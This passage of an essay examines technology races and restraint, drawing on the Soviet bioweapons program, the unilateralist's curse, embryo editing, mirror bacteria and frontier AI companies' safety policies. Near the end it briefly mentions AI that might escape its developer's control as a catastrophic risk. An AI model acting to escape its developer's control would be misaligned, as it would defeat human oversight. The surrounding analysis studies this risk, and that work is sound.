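In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons program. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text of a treaty banning biological weapons, which they signed in 1972. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its own program, which became the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the Soviet program included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover.

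Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about secret weapons work. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, say that this "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). At the least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was making one.

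The United States announced the truth publicly in 1969, but the Soviets had no good way to check it. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. A government that expected its rival to lie could dismiss the announcement as a trick. The American disinformation made this worse because it gave the Soviets less reason to trust their rival's word, the one thing that might have reassured them.

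Fear probably doesn't fully explain why the Soviet biological weapons program continued into the 1990s. The program had begun in the 1920s, and by the 1970s the careers of many scientists and officers depended on it. Officials who wanted to expand it had a strong motive to believe that the Americans were cheating. That false belief is a more convincing explanation for the anthrax weapon than for the entire program.

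### Whether to believe a claim of a race

These cases are good reasons to be suspicious of claims that a country is in a race. Compton and the Air Force both benefited from the fears they raised. Secrecy kept doubts from spreading. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the estimate that disproved the missile gap was top secret. Once governments had built large programs, they found new reasons to continue them. A government that starts a crash program because of a mistaken belief about a rival may also create the race it feared.

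But these cases can't show how often such fears are wrong, because people remember them as examples of mistakes. Sometimes the fear is justified. Before the First World War, Britain complained that Germany was building a navy to use against it, and Jervis writes that Britain was right about the navy's purpose. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as it did when the Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test in 1949, years earlier than American analysts had expected.

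It can also be reasonable to act on a fear that is probably false. With the payoffs used earlier, where a state caught unprepared gets −10, an 8 percent chance that the rival is racing is almost enough to justify racing too. In 1942 nobody could have put the chance of a German bomb that low, so it would be unfair to judge Compton only by what the Allies learned later.

If racing provokes a rival that would otherwise have held back, the payoff from racing alone falls from 3 to 1, the same as for a joint race. The chance that the rival is already racing must then be above about 21 percent for racing to be the better choice. Provocation matters more for a public buildup than for a secret project like Groves's, which couldn't provoke the Germans if they didn't know about it. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a government needs to estimate how its rival will respond as well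 as how bad losing would be.

Better information helps in either case. Jervis argues that inspections can help when each side is willing to cooperate if the other is. He also suggests breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. A government can also decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down. Groves demanded that every doubt be removed, which was hardly possible until Germany had lost the war.

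### How race language narrows choices

Calling something a race can affect what governments do. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that race rhetoric about AI could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing. A government that thinks of AI as a race may believe that safety rules and cooperation would make it lose.

Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University, makes a similar argument in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She says that since nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule is "don't slow down ..." The economist Diane Coyle adds that the arms race metaphor makes smaller countries feel they have to choose a side. The British railway memo of 1903 had the same flaw, since it compared ways of racing and left out the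 option of not racing.

This account of how people reason is plausible but hard to test. Governments may use race language because they have already decided to compete, in which case the language results from the decision rather than causing it. If a rival really is racing, a government that avoids the word will still have to respond.

### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

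The US government thinks it is racing China. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Officials under President Joe Biden worried that the first country to achieve AGI would gain lasting dominance, and in October 2022 they restricted China's access to advanced chips.

There is evidence that China is competing too. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. After DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that the race was "very competitive." China's five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will explore ways to develop general AI.

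Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, argues that technology companies have exaggerated the contest. It draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for looser copyright rules.

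The companies' motives don't prove them wrong, but Transformer also gives evidence about China itself. The government's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an aging population. The government hasn't centralized the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, because they think AGI will need a body to explore the world.

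Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Chinese companies may spend less on computing because American export controls keep them from buying the best chips, not because they are less interested in AGI. A government wouldn't describe a secret AGI project in a public plan. Like Groves in 1944, American analysts can't easily prove that a rival has no secret project.

The two countries are certainly competing to sell AI, use it and set its standards. The evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI is much weaker. This matters because a country that mainly wants to use AI in its factories loses little by agreeing to limits on the most dangerous systems.

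American policy could change what China wants. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant there said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's view, but it illustrates the security dilemma well. Officials in Beijing who read that the United States seeks global dominance have a reason to race, even if they had not planned to.

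## Whether the least cautious developer decides, and technologies that were held back

A developer that misjudges a technology can do as much harm as a government that starts a race by misjudging its rival, even if the developer has no rival and no wish to win. When any one of several developers can release something that nobody can take back, the most optimistic developer's judgment determines whether it is released.

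### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of this curse. If each member of a group can act alone, and each acts whenever it thinks the results would be good, the group will act too often.

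Suppose ten laboratories could each release a genetically modified mosquito that would do more harm than good. All ten want only what is best for everyone, and each studies the evidence separately. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the release would be good. The chance that all ten avoid this mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one laboratory releases the mosquito. For *N* laboratories that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

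This can happen even if none of the laboratories is greedy or biased. The average of their ten estimates would probably be about right, but the outcome depends on the highest one. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Ten well-meaning laboratories that each decide alone cause the harm about two times in three, which looks like strong support for the intent claim. But if all ten voted and obeyed the result, a release would require at least six to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. This depends on every laboratory obeying the vote. If one ignores the result, the chance of a release rises to 10 percent.

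Laboratories can also become more careful without talking to one another, by each asking what it should conclude if it turned out to be the only one in favor of going ahead. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the typical error in an estimate is as large as the typical benefit or harm at stake. A laboratory that is the only one able to act should go ahead if it expects any benefit. If four laboratories are able to act, each should go ahead only if it expects a benefit at least as large as the typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that whether the curse affects those who can act alone depends on how they reason.

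The 65 percent figure also assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be only 10 percent. Real laboratories read many of the same papers, so the true figure would usually be between the two.

A prize makes the problem worse. In the example, no laboratory gains anything by being the one that releases the mosquito. If the first to release it won a large contract, some laboratories might go ahead despite serious doubts. If this raised each laboratory's chance of going ahead from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one would release the mosquito would rise from 65 to 89 percent.

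Some people object that the world has benefited a lot from people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, and so may have benefited from a push toward acting alone. The objection is weakest when an action is irreversible and there is no hurry, because a laboratory that holds back this year can still act next year.

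### "If I don't, someone else will"

A laboratory that wants to go ahead can use the curse as an excuse, because its refusal seems to achieve nothing if somebody else is going to release the mosquito anyway. The table shows how often this excuse would be correct if each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of going ahead.

| Laboratories able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance that another goes ahead if one refuses |
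|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% |

If one laboratory refuses to release a technology, it will probably prevent the release when there are only two laboratories, but probably not when there are twenty. A developer is therefore replaceable only if many others are able to do the same and at least one of them is willing. People who say "someone else will" often show only that others are able to.

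The excuse can also be self-fulfilling. If each of the ten laboratories believes that another is about to act, all ten may go ahead, even if none would have done so otherwise.

Even a replaceable developer can delay a technology somewhat by refusing to work on it. Suppose two companies are working on a technology, each with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The technology arrives after one year on average, or two if one company withdraws. With ten companies at 0.1 each, the average wait is again one year, but one withdrawal adds only about six weeks. The delay would be slightly shorter if the remaining companies responded by working harder, as they do in Loury's patent race. It would be longer if the company that withdrew was far ahead or employed irreplaceable people.

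Evidence from earlier races suggests the delay can be substantial. Without Celera, biologists would probably have waited one to three years longer for a draft of the human genome. In Hill and Stein's data, only about one in ten of the most promising proteins had two teams working on them at the same time, so most of those scientists had nobody ready to replace them immediately, although someone might have started later.

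Careful developers sometimes make a better version of the argument, which is that if they leave, someone more reckless will win. This may be true, but it justifies joining a race only if the careful developer takes the place of a reckless one. If the reckless developer stays in, the race has one more competitor, which in Loury's model makes the technology arrive sooner.

### Whether invention is inevitable

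The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, write that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order," regardless of what anyone chooses now. The Cosmos Institute quotes their argument to criticize it.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a more modest "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that better instruments and general knowledge would eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort.

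Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however much effort people put in, and others might be feasible but never interest anyone enough to develop them. The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline. Even if nobody has built a technology after 500 years, somebody might still build it later.

The conjecture also leaves open most of what people disagree about in a technology race. A capability can exist without anyone using it, and Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, and the choices people make.

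Suppose somebody is certain to build a dangerous device eventually, and a reliable defense against it will take ten years to develop. If the device has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, there is a 63 percent chance that it arrives before the defense does. If restraint cuts the hazard rate to 0.05, the chance falls to 39 percent. Restraint can therefore make the defense much more likely to be ready in time, even if it can't prevent the device from being built.

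The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested in 2015 how competition could push history along a fixed path even if individuals are free to choose. A society that turns down a useful technology may become poorer or weaker than its neighbors. Its neighbors may then conquer it, or it may give in and adopt the technology. People's choices seem to matter a great deal over a few years in one country, but over centuries the societies that remain will mostly be the ones that adopted whatever made them rich and powerful.

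*Technological Change and the International System* offers some evidence for this mechanism. It argues that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear becoming vulnerable. However, most of the technology in the study came from abroad, so the study is better evidence of how inventions spread than of whether anyone would have made them.

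Dafoe's mechanism works only on technologies that bring wealth or power. A country that bans editing human embryos is unlikely to lose a war because of it, at least for a generation. The mechanism also depends on rivals being free to adopt what one society rejects, so an agreement covering all the strongest states could interrupt it. If Dafoe is right, restraint should be most common where a technology gives a country little advantage over others.

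### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause the research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

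The table compares this case with two later ones.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Babies from edited embryos | Mirror-image bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Scientific credit, with profits still uncertain | Small for preventing disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Scientific credit and possible uses in making medicines |
| Capable actors | A fairly small group of laboratories | Many could try, but perhaps none could do it safely | None yet |
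| Visibility | High, because scientists had to publish to get credit | Low until somebody announces a birth | Fairly high so far, because scientists publish the early steps |
| Enforcement | Pressure from colleagues, then funding rules | National laws, patent licenses and prison | Mostly voluntary |

Bostrom and colleagues regard the 1974 pause as a successful way of lifting the unilateralist's curse, because the scientists replaced their separate judgments with a joint one. It helped that biologists wanted the respect of the people who asked for the pause. Anyone who broke it would have had to keep the result secret or publish proof of the breach. Since everyone stopped at about the same time, most laboratories also lost little ground to the others by waiting.

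The prize soon became much larger. Entrepreneurs founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant DNA, and several groups raced to produce insulin in bacteria. By then the NIH had turned the guidelines into rules for the research it funded. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The next year a Harvard group led by the biologist Walter Gilbert flew to a British military laboratory because it needed a more secure facility to work with human DNA. Genentech won the race with an insulin gene built from chemicals, which largely kept its work outside the rules.

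Competition put pressure on the rules but did not destroy them, and the rules may even have affected who won. But restraint was easier here than it seems, because the scientists had agreed to pause for only a few months and most expected to go back to work. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. We can't tell from Asilomar whether the restraint would have survived if the experiments had proved dangerous and very profitable.

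### Babies from edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Many laboratories had the same gene-editing tool, CRISPR, and leading scientists agreed that it was not yet safe to use in a pregnancy, but a single scientist who disagreed could still use it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Stein (2025) reported for NPR that He Jiankui has since vowed to resume his work on gene-edited babies.

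His experiment did not set off an immediate rush. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked in the field for six years, said he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take embryo editing into clinics until 2025, when several companies suddenly appeared. They included Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics.

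Few couples would need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. Most couples at risk can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. India may have up to 200 such couples for one blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands for sickle cell disease.

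Enhancement could be worth far more. In vitro fertilization (IVF) accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, and many of those parents might pay for a taller or healthier child. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in 2025 that there was no real benefit in using the technology against disease, and that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby." Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, because so many genes affect it, but parents might pay for it anyway.

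Competition could then spread from companies to families. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would edit their children's genes reluctantly. He gives the example of a parent who has faced racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin color. Such parents might use the technology even if they would prefer that it didn't exist.

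Attempting an edit is much easier than doing it safely. One of Preventive's founders estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. But CRISPR may change only some of the embryo's cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo can pass the test and still contain dangerous errors. Newer tools cause fewer errors, but they don't solve this problem. Three professional societies estimated in 2025 that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks fully. Berry said that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

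The United States has no direct criminal ban on embryo editing, but for about ten years Congress's annual spending bills have included a paragraph of roughly 100 words that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. This makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with one, and Hurlbut says the paragraph has "held a line." The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the main editing tools, also forbids licensees to use them to start such a pregnancy.

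National laws apply only within a country's borders, however. A co-founder of Bootstrap Bio has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that if everyone obeys national law, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries instead, and the country with the most favorable view of the technology decides whether it goes ahead.

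Manhattan Genomics shows how hard it can be to judge a developer by its stated intentions. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions." The company closed in March 2026. According to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, co-founder Eriona Hysolli blamed disagreements over a separately governed company of the same name in the Cayman Islands, which she said had confused Manhattan Genomics' "open and transparent mission."

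Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and to follow federal rules. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions. The center campaigns against embryo editing, so it isn't neutral about her plans. In September 2026 the company was still testing its technology on cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026).

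Restraint therefore failed to prevent the first edited babies, but it has probably delayed a commercial market by years. It is hard to say how many, because the technology was also too unreliable for most companies to want to sell it. The next few years will be a better test of restraint, since the tools are improving and investors are interested.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. In all known life, DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems, predators and most medicines work by fitting the ordinary forms, so they might not recognize or stop it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) warns that such bacteria could spread through the environment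 and irreversibly harm people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about the danger of mirror biology, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell but gave up the project. She says she changed her mind when she learned about the risks. She was in a position to develop the technology and had already received funding for it, so her decision is direct evidence that changing what developers want can change what they do.

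Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to do so in ten to 30 years. Restraint is easier this early, because no company has a product to lose and no laboratory is about to finish. The benefits also seem modest. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, but chemists can make many of these molecules without a living cell. Whoever created a dangerous mirror bacterium would also be exposed to it.

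The main difficulty is that restraint has to last. RAND wants to prevent "anyone, anywhere" from creating mirror life, because the knowledge could spread quickly once one such organism existed. If ten laboratories were able to make one, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so within 30 years is 95 percent. If each laboratory's chance were 0.1 percent per year, it would still be 26 percent.

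These numbers are a good reason to stop some of the work leading up to a living mirror cell before anyone can make one. Scientists are most likely to disagree about this step, because some of that work could also produce useful drugs. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that scientists have been pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Drug researchers would lose little from a ban on mirror organisms but a lot from a ban on every mirror molecule.

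It is also unclear which regulator would notice if a laboratory went too far. Tucholski (2026) points out in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that much biotechnology oversight depends on particular DNA sequences or organisms. Synthetic cells range from mixtures of chemicals that can't reproduce to systems with their own genome, so they don't fit these categories well. A laboratory working toward a mirror cell could fall into a similar gap, because it might complete most of the steps before it made anything that counted as an organism.

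So far the effort has been fast and unusually united, but it has lasted only two years, and nobody has yet had to turn down a working method. It shows that scientists can agree to avoid a technology before it exists, but not that such an agreement can last for 30 years.

### Whether restraint works only when the prize is small

These three cases could be rare exceptions. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has looked for more. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of three of these cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

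The survey is good evidence against the idea that people always develop whatever would be valuable. It can't show how often they hold back, because the researchers looked specifically for cases of restraint. Some of the technologies in it may also have failed for ordinary reasons, such as cost. But historians are more likely to notice an invention than a decision not to invent something, so many cases of restraint may have left no record.

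A more serious objection is that the technologies that were held back offered only small rewards. Geoengineering seems to be a counterexample. It means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, yet no country has tried it on a large scale.

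But if one country cooled the planet, every other country would feel the effects too, including those that had paid nothing. The country that acted first would gain little over the others and might be blamed for any droughts that followed. Geoengineering is a good example of where the unilateralist's curse could apply, but countries have little reason to race for it, so it doesn't show that people can resist a technology that would make the first to develop it rich.

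Covid-19 vaccines are a closer example. In 2020 companies were competing for a large market, and Pfizer sold about $37 billion worth of its vaccine in 2021. The companies could have tried to test their vaccines faster by vaccinating volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, and thousands of people offered to take part. Instead, the companies ran ordinary trials with tens of thousands of people and waited for some to catch the virus naturally.

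The companies held back even though they were racing for a very large prize. But a company would have needed regulators to accept the results of a faster trial, so it could gain little by running one alone. The virus was also spreading so quickly that the ordinary trials produced results within a few months. The case shows that a shared regulator can keep competitors from taking a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that they would have held back without one.

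The size of a prize also depends partly on other people's decisions. Embryo editing has no legal market in the United States because Congress has kept the FDA from considering it. He Jiankui may have expected fame for his experiment, but he went to prison. Biologists who broke the 1974 pause would have risked losing their colleagues' respect. In such cases, restraint helped make the prize small, so the small prize can't fully explain the restraint.

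Still, the objection is largely right about the most dangerous races. None of these cases combined the prospect of a fortune or decisive military power for a single developer, several rivals close to building the same technology, and no regulator to stop them. Biological weapons did offer some hope of military power, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after the United States gave up its own.

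## AI companies that race while calling for restraint

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the companies that build them, offers developers both a fortune and a rival about to claim it, a combination that embryo editing and mirror bacteria have so far lacked. It is also a good test of whether intentions can stop a race, because the founders of two of the leading companies said they feared one.

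### Founded by people who feared a race

In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email, which came out in a later lawsuit, is a clear example of the argument that if we don't build a technology, someone else will.

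In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity between competitors means less danger, and OpenAI was promising to have very little enmity toward a careful rival. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge" to have any influence, so it would keep racing until a rival was nearly finished.

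OpenAI also capped its investors' returns. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman explained that the cap was meant to keep the company from being tempted to make unlimited money by deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The cap went beyond good intentions because it changed what investors stood to gain from winning the race.

Neither safeguard lasted. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles left out the promise to step aside. OpenAI had never stepped aside for anyone, and the promise had always been weak because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify. Also in April, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things," and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody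 holds the ring.

Another change in OpenAI's language matters less. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely." The mission is now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity," wording that Willison (2026) dates to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. The 2018 charter defined the mission in almost the same words, so the deletion is poor evidence that the company's aims changed in 2024.

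Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that its founders weren't confident this would go well. It warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deployed AI they couldn't trust. Anthropic decided to build frontier models anyway, largely because it thought safety researchers needed to work on them.

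### What Hassabis and Amodei said in Davos

Hassabis and Amodei appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" so that society could get AI right, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." Hassabis made his remark about supporting a pause in another session, in response to a question that assumed every company and country would join.

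Amodei and Hassabis both said they couldn't slow down alone. The podcast The AI Daily Brief quotes Amodei as saying this was because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. The two were also competing hard with each other. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of their joint session, Hassabis says he was always confident that his company would get back to the top of the leaderboards, and Amodei describes using models that write code and do AI research to build the next models faster.

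Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma, because Hassabis and Amodei would each prefer to slow down but neither would do so alone. That could also be true in an assurance game, if neither expected the others to hold back. Their statements fit an assurance game somewhat better, since both men described restraint by everyone as the best outcome, not just better than a race. But Amodei also said an agreement would have to be enforceable, and in an assurance game nobody has to force companies to hold back. He may think his own company is in an assurance game and some of its rivals are not.

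One rival that will race regardless is enough to prevent restraint. Suppose Company A has the payoffs of the bicycle companies' assurance game, so it prefers to be careful if its rival is. Company B has the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma, so it goes fast whatever A does. A then does better by going fast too, even if it sincerely wants both companies to be careful.

Restraint is also harder with more companies. Suppose A faces four rivals that may all want to be careful, and holding back is worth nothing to A if even one of them races. A should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that all four will. If they decide independently, A must be about 84 percent sure that each one will hold back. With nine rivals, it must be about 93 percent sure of each.

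When nobody expects rivals to stop, it is also easy to say that you would stop if they did. Both men can benefit from seeming reluctant, since it makes them look responsible without slowing their companies down. The companies' written safety policies are better evidence, because they state in advance what each company will do if its rivals are careful or careless.

### What the companies promise if a rival moves first

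In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to require stronger safeguards as those abilities grew. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

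In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table compares what the different versions promise and how they deal with rivals.

| Version | Main promise | What happens if a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
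| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Delay if well ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures | Anthropic makes no promise to delay, but may choose to |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem." If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

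The new commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace all of its own researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. For these models, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations.

In one scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it can. This is how a company in an assurance game would behave, and it commits Anthropic to holding back even when it could gain by racing against careful rivals. But the condition is hard to meet, because a single competitor that is careless or keeps its precautions secret would release Anthropic from the promise.

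If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead." If it leads by six months and its rivals keep working, it can delay for less than six months before the promise lapses. This closely resembles the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

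Anthropic does not promise to pause if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to the policy's history on Anthropic's website. But rivals can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires in a given area if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to prove it. OpenAI reasons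 that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause, although Anthropic had put a similar one in a footnote six months earlier. A company that followed OpenAI's conditions could never start a race to weaken safeguards, because it would always stay more careful than the rival it was responding to. But if that rival was reckless, the company could weaken its own safeguards almost as far. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it said it would revise the framework.

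Google takes rivals into account less directly. It says in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release despite the danger of misuse, it considers what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

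This reasoning works fairly well for misuse but badly for AI that might escape its developer's control. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model allows it, so a second unprotected model may not add much danger. But if each of two systems has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second one raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent. Google lists rivals' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards on models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers every category of danger the company tracks, including AI that improves itself. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out lower safeguards when a second system would add risk in this way, but OpenAI's own leaders would make that judgment.

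### The case for a careful developer at the front

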